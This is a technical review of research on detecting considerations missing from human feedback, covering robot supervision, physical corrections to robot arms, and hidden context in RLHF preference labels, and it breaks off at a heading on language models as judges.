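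Two supervisors with different standards can also make feedback look inconsistent. If one works on weekdays and the other at weekends, the algorithm may add the day of the week as a feature, which predicts their answers until the rota changes. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), a later dissertation on these systems, extends the basic model to several operators whose condition can vary over time. It also considers feedback about what a person expects the robot to do next, which a system could otherwise attribute to the wrong moment.

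Visiting each situation often enough becomes harder as the model grows. Three levels of traffic, two of visibility and 24 hours of the day make 144 combinations. At ten crossings a day, spread evenly, the robot would need 432 days to encounter each combination 30 times. A feedback model that generalises between similar situations needs fewer crossings, but in practice they will not be spread evenly, which raises the number needed. In the Amherst simulation, the car learned to avoid the crowded town centre because driving there required too much help. This reduced the burden on the human, but also the feedback that could have revealed why she intervened there.

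The argument has gaps even when its premises hold. According to the first proof sketch, features that influence the human always correlate with her feedback at least as strongly as features that do not. This is false under the published scoring rule. Suppose doors come in three equally common sizes, and she approves only light ones. "Light" has a correlation of 1 with approval, but "medium" and "heavy" each have a correlation of −0.5, so size scores 0.67. A two-valued decoy feature that matches her answer nine times in ten, whether she approves or refuses, scores about 0.78 and goes to validation first. The algorithm may still add size in a later round, but the decoy stays in the model.

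The later proofs avoid this claim by assuming that the algorithm will find any group of features that qualifies as a discriminator. But a feature qualifies only if it improves the predictions by the margin $\alpha$. If visibility affected only one answer in a hundred, adding it could raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a margin of five points would always exclude it. Strict validation can miss features that matter in only a few states, as Basich and colleagues recognise in the 2021 paper, and those states might include the most dangerous crosswalk on campus.

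Both later papers also remark that adding a feature never makes a well-predicted state indiscriminate. This is true only because the original state no longer exists once the new feature divides it. Suppose the supervisor has approved 96 of 100 crossings, including all 90 by day but only six of the ten at night. Adding the time of day creates an indiscriminate night-time state with a 60/40 split. This is an improvement, since the earlier average had hidden a problem, but the number of indiscriminate states can therefore rise before it falls.

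### Features that matter only together

Ranking features by correlation can fail when two features matter only in combination. Suppose the supervisor approves a door if it is light and opens by pushing, or heavy and opens by pulling, and refuses the other two kinds. If all four kinds are equally common, she approves half the doors of each weight and half of each opening type. Neither feature correlates with approval, so a decoy with a slight chance correlation ranks above both. Even if the algorithm tested either feature alone, it would not improve the predictions, and validation would reject it.

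This pattern can occur in practice. For example, people in one country may expect a robot to pass them on the right, while people in another expect it to pass on the left. Predicting a complaint then requires knowing both the country and the side the robot passed on.

Basich and colleagues noted in 2022 that some features help only in combination, so they define a discriminator as a group of features. This definition does not ensure that the search finds such a group. The selection method in their experiments, mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), favours features that are individually related to the feedback and not redundant with those already selected. In the door example, no feature is individually related to the feedback. If the algorithm scored pairs, each of the four kinds of door would have a correlation of 0.58 with approval or refusal, and the pair would stand out. The feedback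 model on the simulated campus could represent interactions between pairs, so the weakness is in how the algorithm chooses candidates.

An exact balance is rare, and the method may work with even a small imbalance. If 70 per cent of both light and heavy doors were push doors, the supervisor would approve 70 per cent of the light doors and 30 per cent of the heavy ones, so size would have a correlation of 0.4 with approval. Once the model included size, the opening mechanism would explain all the remaining variation, and the method would find it in the next round.

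Whether the first of these rounds succeeds depends on the validation rule. Both later papers use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. With size alone, the coefficient would be 0.4, which passes the 2022 rule (a positive value at least 0.2 above the current model's) but fails the 2021 rule (a value above 0.5). Under the 2021 rule, the search would therefore stop one step short of a complete explanation.

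The published experiments did not include this difficulty. The cautious driver's rule combines features, since rain matters to her only at night, but each feature also affects her feedback on its own. If sun, rain and snow were equally common, she would take control in a third of the car's attempts to pass an obstacle by day and two thirds at night. An algorithm that examined features one at a time would detect the difference.

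The method proposed in the 2022 article tests single features first and then larger groups until one passes validation. Twenty unused features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a computer can easily check. The supervisor's time is scarcer, because with so many candidates and only 30 answers, some groups will fit by chance.

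## Detecting a missing feature when no known objective explains a correction

The refinement algorithm needs dozens of recorded answers before it can test a feature, but a robot arm that someone pushes aside has only that push to learn from and must respond while it is still moving. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes an arm to keep it farther from her body. The arm's model has no feature for distance to people, but her push also changes the arm's height, so the arm learns to move closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues call this *unintended learning* and propose a way to recognise such pushes and learn less from them.

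### Why ordinary uncertainty does not help

A robot can keep a probability for each candidate objective instead of settling on one. After each push, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each objective's probability by the chance of that push if that objective were correct, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

Suppose a person could push a robot in 100 different ways, and the robot has three candidate objectives, all equally probable at first. She gives a push that is very unlikely under all three.

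| Candidate objective | Probability of this push | Belief after one push | Belief after three such pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the table | 0.002 | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Stay away from the laptop | 0.0005 | 16.7% | 1.5% |
| Move efficiently | 0.0005 | 16.7% | 1.5% |

A person who pushed at random would produce this push with probability 0.01, so even the best objective makes it five times less likely than random pushing does. The rescaling removes that information because it preserves only the ratios between the three numbers. After three identical pushes, the robot is almost certain of an objective that explains none of them.

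In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) observed a simulated robot arm that inferred the wrong goal while helping its operator steer. The operator moved directly towards a goal that was missing from the arm's list. All the listed goals explained the movement badly, but one fitted less badly than the others, and the probability the arm assigned to it quickly rose to 1. An arm that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong place.

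### Inferring the coefficient along with the objective

Most methods fix the rationality coefficient $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues let the robot infer it together with the objective. If the known features explain what a person does, some objective will fit well with a high $\beta$. If they don't, her behaviour looks close to random under every objective, and a low $\beta$ fits best. Bobu and colleagues therefore treat the estimated $\beta$ as a measure of how well the robot's model explains her behaviour, and later work calls it *situational confidence*.

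Suppose the robot in the example also considers $\beta = 0$, which gives every push a probability of 0.01 whatever the objective. It starts with equal belief in all six combinations of objective and coefficient. After one push, the probability that $\beta$ is zero rises from 50 to 91 per cent, while belief in staying close to the table rises only from 33 to 36 per cent. After three pushes, they are 99.7 and 33.5 per cent. The robot has learned almost nothing about the objective, which is appropriate here.

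This caution does little harm when the model is adequate. If the first push had had a probability of 0.2 under the table objective, belief in that objective would have risen to 91 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent under the ordinary method.

For demonstrations, where a person guides the arm along a whole path $x$, the calculation is

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,\theta^\top \Phi(x))}{\sum_{\bar{x}} \exp(-\beta\,\theta^\top \Phi(\bar{x}))}, \qquad b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta).$$

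Here $\Phi(x)$ contains the total of each feature along the path, $b$ is the robot's belief before the demonstration, and $b'$ is its belief afterwards. The minus sign appears because the weights $\theta$ describe costs. Since only the product of $\beta$ and $\theta$ matters, the weights must have a fixed length, or the robot could not compare values of $\beta$.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* extends the 2018 method to demonstrations and approximates the sum with 1,500 sample paths. It uses 19 sets of weights and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. The robot can signal that a feature may be missing when the most probable $\beta$ is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights.

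How a robot should respond to a correction it cannot explain depends on the task. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, suggests that the robot should stop and ask if a misunderstanding could be serious. If it already knows the task and is only accommodating preferences, it could ignore the correction. In the experiments, the robot instead learned from each input in proportion to its confidence that it could explain that input.

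### From a push to a change of weights

The full calculation is too slow for a robot arm that must react to a push immediately. Bobu and colleagues use a simpler test, which checks whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows. If a much smaller push would have changed those features by the same amount, the person was probably trying to change something else.

Let $u_H$ be her push and $u^*$ the smallest push with the same effect on the known features. The estimate is

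$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can push and $\lambda$ is the cost of her effort.

Suppose a simplified arm can move in two directions, $\lambda = 1$, and the model includes only height above the table. A person pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. A push of 3 straight down would have changed the height just as much, so the wasted effort is $25 - 9 = 16$ and $\hat{\beta}$ is 0.06. If the person pushes 3 downwards and only 0.5 sideways, the wasted effort is 0.25 and $\hat{\beta}$ is 4.

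Each time the arm detects a push, it goes through six steps:

1. Bend the planned path in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path she wants, and compute its feature totals $\Phi_D$.
2. Find the smallest push that would have given the same totals.
3. Calculate $\hat{\beta}$ from the difference in effort.
4. Compare $\hat{\beta}$ with values from earlier pushes, for which the researchers knew whether the model contained the relevant feature.
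5. Combine this comparison with the size of the feature change to get $p$, roughly the probability that the known features explain the push, and update the weights.
6. Plan a new path and continue.

The update in the fifth step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, p\,(\Phi_D - \Phi_R),$$

where $\Phi_R$ contains the feature totals of the original path and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The usual method assumes $p = 1$. If the usual update would change a weight by 0.5, the new method changes it by 0.05 when $p$ is 0.1. In practice $p$ depends on the new weights, so the arm has to solve the equation numerically.

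### Experiments with corrections

Two studies tested this with a seven-joint JACO arm. They first appeared in 2018, and the 2020 article reports them again with the same figures.

In the first study, researchers told 12 people to push the arm as it carried a cup, to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during the session. Bobu and colleagues later calculated what $\hat{\beta}$ would have been if the arm's model had included various subsets of these features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another.

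Confidence was significantly higher for explained pushes than for unexplained ones (p = 0.0017), where it was close to zero. Unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so an arm that learned from every push would have changed its weights for no good reason. Confidence was also low for some explained pushes, because people varied in how well they made the correction.

The second study compared the new method with the usual update while the arm was learning. Twelve people who had never used the arm corrected two faults: it carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the arm's model contained the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, practised once and then did two recorded rounds with each method.

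| Measure | Feature missing from the model | Feature in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between actual and desired features | smaller with the new method (p = 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | less with the new method (p = 0.0025) | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because the method stops an arm from learning the wrong thing but cannot teach it a missing feature.

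The statistics warrant some caution. Each person contributed 16 recorded rounds, and the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the main tests treated these almost as separate observations. The paper reports the survey result as F(1,7) = 9.15 with p = 0.0046, but that F statistic gives a p of about 0.02, which is still below the usual 5 per cent limit. A sample of 12 is too small for a finding of "no significant difference" to show that the new method is just as good when the model is complete.

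A larger concern is the fourth step of the update. The arm needed examples of unexplained pushes to interpret $\hat{\beta}$, and the researchers collected these for features they could name, including the table distance and cup angle used in the second study. A push motivated by something nobody has thought of might look different. The 2020 article adds that this calibration can profoundly affect the results and that nobody could yet automate it.

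### Experiments with demonstrations

For the new study in the 2020 article, researchers asked 12 people to guide the robot's arm from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model contained three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The researchers calculated the robot's beliefs afterwards.

| What people tried to show | In the model? | What the robot inferred |
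|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | high confidence in the right weights from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from the person's body | no | low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | no | high confidence in avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations, low confidence from others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | no clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

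The first two cases matched the theory's predictions. Even in those cases, the most probable $\beta$ was about 1 for all 12 laptop demonstrations together, compared with 100 for a single good one, because two people had come too close to the laptop. A threshold that suits one careful demonstrator may therefore be too strict for a group.

In the third case, some people happened to avoid the laptop while protecting their clothes. The laptop became a proxy feature, and the robot was confident about the wrong objective. This result contradicts Bobu's summary, which states that confidence was always low when the input was poorly explained. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence because other people had taken paths that ignored the laptop, and the robot needed this variety to detect the problem.

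The fourth case went wrong in the opposite direction. The model included distance to the table, yet people's demonstrations looked poor. The feature added up the distance at every point of the path, so the best path moved the cup down to the table at once and kept it there. People lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them. They knew what they wanted, but the feature's mathematical definition did not match their idea of staying close.

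### What a low or high coefficient can mean

A low coefficient does not by itself prove that a feature is missing. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very unsteady operator heading for a known goal could appear to be heading for a new one. The 2020 article also states that its method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people choose.

In the formula for pushes, $\hat{\beta}$ also depends on how hard someone pushes. If someone makes the same push twice as hard, the wasted effort quadruples and $\hat{\beta}$ falls to a quarter, so a forceful person may seem harder to explain than a gentle one with the same preference. Bobu and colleagues also calculate $\hat{\beta}$ for each feature separately, since people often change several by accident. Suppose the simplified arm's model includes both the table and the laptop, and a person deliberately pushes 3 downwards and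 4 sideways to correct both distances. Her push looks inefficient as a correction to either distance alone, so both estimates may be low even though the model is complete.

Repeated pushes could help distinguish these causes. A clumsy person's errors should vary, whereas someone protecting her clothes will keep pushing the arm away from her body. The coefficient alone does not show this difference, because it measures only how badly the model fits. The robot would have to store the pushes and search them for a pattern, as the campus robot did with its supervisor's answers.

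A high coefficient can also be misleading, as in the four parts of the campus where a system learned to choose routes. When speed is the only feature and its weight is fixed at 1 or −1, the fitted coefficient is the size of the weight learned earlier.

| Where the system learned | Fitted coefficient | Flag at a threshold of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed streets | 0.54 | yes |
| Alleys | 0.66 | yes |
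| Parkland | 2.00 | no |
| Avenues | 2.45 | no |

The model did not include visibility in any of the four places, but the system would detect a problem only on the mixed streets and in the alleys. On the avenues, where speed is a proxy for visibility, it would be more confident than if the supervisor cared only about speed.

A missing feature is harder to detect when the model can represent more objectives. With only three features, an odd push may fit none of the model's objectives, but a neural network can often represent one that explains a single push. Bobu considers this the method's greatest drawback. More varied feedback makes it less likely that one wrong objective will fit everything, but she does not say how much would be enough.

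### What researchers have built on it

In the most direct extension, the robot asks for teaching when its confidence is low. In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot compares its estimate of $\beta$ with a threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. Otherwise, it asks the person to teach it a new feature, then uses the larger model to learn from the original correction. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) keeps the same rule.

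This makes false alarms more harmful. If the 2018 method mistakes a clumsy push for an unexplained one, it only learns less from that push. A robot with the later rule would ask for a lesson about a feature that doesn't exist, and the person might not know what to teach.

Zurek and colleagues used confidence to decide how much a robot arm should help its operator. The arm estimates its confidence, $\hat{\beta}$, for every goal or skill it knows. It then uses the estimate for the most probable one to set its share of control over the movement, $1 - \min(1, 1/\hat{\beta})$. This share is 75 per cent at $\hat{\beta} = 4$ and zero at 1 or below, where the operator has full control. If all the estimates are low, the arm can ask for demonstrations and add the new task to its list.

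Eleven people tested this with a simulated arm and a keyboard, because the pandemic prevented laboratory sessions. When they reached for a goal unknown to the arm or poured from a cup, which it had not yet learned, they needed less effort (p = 0.0005) and made smaller errors (p = 0.005) than with a standard assistant that did not estimate confidence. Their results were about the same as with no assistance, as expected when the arm hands over control. After five demonstrations of each task, the arm's assistance reduced effort in both tasks compared with no assistance, but did not improve accuracy in the simpler reaching task.

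The standard assistant moved more smoothly than the others in the pouring task. According to Zurek and colleagues, this was because it forced people towards the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring at all, so smooth movement was a poor sign that the arm was assisting with the right task.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations require designers to specify the rationality coefficient $\beta$, and proposes inferring it as future work. In its tests on small grid worlds, slightly underestimating a demonstrator's rationality seemed better than overestimating it, which gives some support to choosing a lower $\beta$ when unsure.

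Research on language models also adjusts the coefficient, but for different reasons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward and the rationality of the feedback together. This joint problem is generally not convex, so an ordinary search may stop at a solution that is not the best one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers $\beta$ for individual answers expected to be unreliable, to reduce the influence of human bias.

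Giving less weight to an answer has much the same effect on the learned objective whether the answer reflects bias or a missing feature, but what the system should do next differs. If the campus system treated the supervisor's refusals at blind crosswalks as biased, it would discount the answers that contain information about visibility and have no reason to look for an explanation.

Low confidence doesn't show what explains the correction. Merker and colleagues' separate coefficient for each feature can narrow the search, but only among features on the robot's list. A physical correction is also ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The person could have wanted any of these.

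Their alternative is to replay the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until she finds the movement acceptable. Since the arm's motion stays the same, only the object she moved can explain why her judgment changed. They tested this with a laptop that the arm should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. None of their models learned from arm movements that the laptop mattered. One learned this from the rearranged scenes, while the others marked too large an area as dangerous or failed to connect the danger with the laptop. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. The method also requires the robot to record the relevant object, so moving a lamp would teach it nothing if lamps were missing from its inputs.

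## Considerations hidden in preference labels from many people

A developer who trains a language model usually has only a file of past choices by many people, whereas a person who pushed a robot arm may still be there to explain why. Each label in the file records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator preferred. Developers use these labels to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives every response a score $r$, assuming the noisy-rational choice model with a rationality coefficient of 1. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Developers pool the labels from all annotators, and they give the reward model the texts but no information about the people who compared them.

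Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a preference label but is not an input to the model trained on it. The missing information in the crosswalk example was about the road, but here it may be about the annotator, so two people can give opposite answers about the same pair without either making a mistake.

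Their main example is an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to say less about the grant. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant. Instructions can also be hidden context, as when a company asks some annotators to pick the more helpful response and others to pick the less harmful one, then merges the labels. Annotators who interpret the same instructions differently may also pursue different aims without anyone noticing.

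### How a single score settles disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a quantity named after a voting rule. It is the average probability that a response wins against the responses in the set $A$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a, b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons with $b$ that $a$ wins, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself. The result holds because the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate, just as the learned weight in the two-route example reproduced the overall rate at which the supervisor picked the faster route. The response that wins more often on average therefore gets the higher score.

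Suppose ten students, six of whom qualify for a grant, compare three answers to a question about paying for their studies. The scenario is invented, but the values below come from one of the paper's proofs.

| Answer | Value to the six who qualify | Value to three others | Value to the last student | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to the grant | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
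| Budgeting tips | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Link to the finance office | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The guide has by far the highest average value, and six in ten students prefer it to each alternative. Nine in ten prefer the tips to the link, which gives the tips the highest Borda count. The fitted scores are 1.17 for the tips, 1.03 for the guide and 0 for the link, so a chatbot trained to maximise the score would offer everyone budgeting tips. The reward model also predicts that 46 per cent of students will choose the guide over the tips, although 60 per cent do.

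This ranking depends on which other answers are in the data. Without the link, the guide would come first, because it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with the tips. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can exploit this. If two of the six students who qualify falsely claimed to prefer the link to the tips, the Borda count of the tips would fall to 0.53 and the guide would come first.

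Borda count and average value give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Errors from ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition. The grant guide example does not meet it, because the guide's value varies from 0 to 10 between people, while the link's value is the same for everyone.

More comparisons would not solve the problem. Suppose half the annotators value response B 3 points more than response A, and the other half value it 1 point less. On average, B is better by 1 point. If the first half instead valued B 1 point more and the second half 3 points less, B would be worse by 1 point on average. Both cases produce an even split of votes, so no method that uses only the votes can tell them apart. Numerical ratings could, if people used the scale in the same way. But average value is not always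 a better guide than votes, because it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Real datasets contain a few responses to each prompt, and a neural network has to generalise between prompts. The Borda count therefore approximates what happens in practice.

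### Predicting a spread of values

*Distributional preference learning* replaces the single score with a range of possible values for each response. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that $a$ wins is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $a$ wins 92 per cent of the time. With standard deviations of 2, it wins 64 per cent. Another version, the categorical model, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

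The model learns the spread from the same comparisons, because a response that divides people has an unusual pattern of wins. The grant guide wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against each of the tips and the link, even though the tips are much more popular than the link. A very wide spread for the guide reproduces all these rates almost exactly, and it also gives the guide the highest mean. Unlike the uncertainty that comes from having few labels, this spread remains however many labels the developers collect.

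For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

the share of the variation in value that the text of the responses explains. A low $r^2$ suggests strong hidden context. Like a low rationality coefficient, it does not identify the cause, which may be disagreement, differing instructions or plain noise.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models, based on the 2023 language model Llama 2, did not receive the criterion for each pair as an input. The researchers also collected 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher.

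| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

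The cautious versions score a response by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted range. This lowers the scores of responses that are helpful but harmful, because they rate differently on helpfulness and harmlessness. Without this cautious scoring, the distributional models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did.

The $r^2$ of the mean-and-variance model was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered $r^2$ in both models, but the same value of 0.53 came from mixed labels in the mean-and-variance model and from harmlessness labels alone in the categorical model. $r^2$ is therefore useful for comparing datasets with the same model but has little meaning alone.

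The researchers created much of this hidden context themselves. In the original data, the two groups of annotators had worked with very different prompts, so the reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. When it used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that the method can detect a strong, planted conflict, which is easier than finding several weak ones that nobody knows about. The researchers measured how reward models rank existing responses, but did not test a chatbot trained with those models.

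### Inferring what kind of annotator gave the labels

A spread of values shows that people disagree, but not who would like which response. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, explain why this matters when a system takes several steps. Suppose steps A and B are each worth 2 to one group and nothing to another, while step C has the opposite values. The plan AB gives the groups 4 and 0, and BC gives them 2 each. All three steps have the same spread, so a model that stores only spreads can't distinguish the unfair plan AB from BC. They instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which should suit some group. They start with random candidates and repeatedly keep those that satisfy the recorded preferences, going through the preferences in a new random order each time so that no group always has priority.

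*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a *latent variable* $z$ for each annotator, a short list of numbers that nobody observes directly. One network estimates $z$ from a few pairs the person has already labelled (one to eight in the language experiments). A reward model then scores a response $a$ as $r(a, z)$, so the same text can get different scores for different people. The only extra information needed is which labels came from the same person.

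They compared reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by how often these predicted the preferences of simulated users.

| Simulated users | Standard | Distributional | Latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with different favourite pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| The same two, only pairs they disagree on | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two, one valuing helpfulness and one honesty | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
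| Four, each valuing a different quality | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The other methods scored low partly because of how the test was designed. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty users agreed, and a model that gives each response a single score can't do better than chance when two equally common types of user always disagree. The gain also shrank with four types of user. Real annotators have many partly overlapping preferences, which makes them harder to sort into types.

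Comparisons don't reveal the scale of a person's values, so in simulated control tasks Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw score with the probability that the response would beat others for the same $z$. This is in effect a Borda count for each type of user, which avoids the unfairness of pooling different types.

The latent variable $z$ can identify people with similar tastes without revealing what those tastes are. Because $z$ describes a person, it also represents a stable preference, such as one for honesty, better than a consideration that changes with the task. If someone wants brief answers at work and long ones at home, a $z$ inferred from a few work labels will be wrong at home.

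### When people write the questions they judge

Users of a chatbot often write the prompt and then choose between the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show why this is a problem even if the reward model is given the user's aim. A person who wants help asks ordinary questions, while one who is testing for harm asks dangerous ones, so the labels contain little evidence of how the first person would want a dangerous question answered. Statisticians call this *confounding*, because the aim affects both what people see and how they judge it.

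Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with the relabelled HH-RLHF data, which contain judgements by both criteria for both kinds of prompt. They varied the share of training examples in which the aim matched the kind of prompt. When it always matched, three different reward models did well on further matching examples, but each was less than 55 per cent accurate on mismatched ones. Accuracy on mismatched examples rose as their share of the training data increased.

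A reward model with separate outputs for the two aims was also more accurate than one that received the aim as another input. Accuracy rose further when the researchers trained the model to remove information about the aim from its internal description of the text, especially when confounding was strong. But no design could make up for having no mismatched examples.

Prompts that reveal people's aims also make hidden context harder to detect. In the original HH-RLHF data, a reward model could use the prompt to predict which criterion applied, so less unexplained disagreement was left to show up as a spread in its predicted scores. The problem would appear only when somebody with a different aim asked the same question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think the best remedy is to assign prompts at random to a representative group of people. Their experiments do not show how well anyone can correct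 for unknown aims, because their models received every user's aim and some of the labels came from GPT-3.5.

### Finding features that nobody named

Developers can also search the labels for the considerations themselves. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that does not need a list of candidate features in advance. It has four steps:

1. Convert each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's.
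2. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a learned set. Here the set has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and ask it to describe the difference in words. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if its answers correlate significantly with the feature.
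4. Test whether the feature predicts which response people chose, allowing for the difference in length.

The first three steps do not use the preference labels, so developers can check what a dataset can measure before paying annotators. If the two responses never differ in some respect, the labels can't reveal a preference about it, just as choices in the parkland revealed nothing about visibility. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions but saw different kinds of responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

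The method found different preferences in different datasets. The table shows how much a response's predicted win rate changes, in percentage points, when the response has the feature.

| Source of labels | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
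| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | gives no opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit votes | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Users of LMArena vote against refusals, while annotators of HH-RLHF prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests. If a developer merges the two datasets, the source of each label becomes hidden context. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports a small set of preferences that applies across topics. Both findings can hold if people in different settings respond to similar features but weigh them differently.

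On average over the seven datasets, the features scored 0.672 at predicting choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. The named features therefore capture about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the rest has no description yet. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, because their method is unlikely to detect correctness.

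*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead compresses preference data into a list of written principles. Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder with a version of this approach that prompts a language model. They found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences with the autoencoder, which also revealed the votes against refusals on LMArena that the prompting approach missed.

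Developers can use a named feature to choose which labels to change. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained with the changed labels chose the safe response in 46.2 per cent of safety tests, up from 8.9 per cent with the original labels. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The model did no worse on other tests. These results do not settle whether developers should overrule their annotators in this way.

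Named features can also show where annotators differ. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed most about paragraphs and bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Giving each annotator a personal weight for this one feature, learned from up to 16 of their conversations, raised predictive accuracy by at most 1.1 points on the same scale. That is far less than the gain from the latent variable with simulated users, but this test used real people and included pairs on which they agreed. A developer can also see what such a weight represents and choose to personalise layout but not politics.

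### Language models as judges

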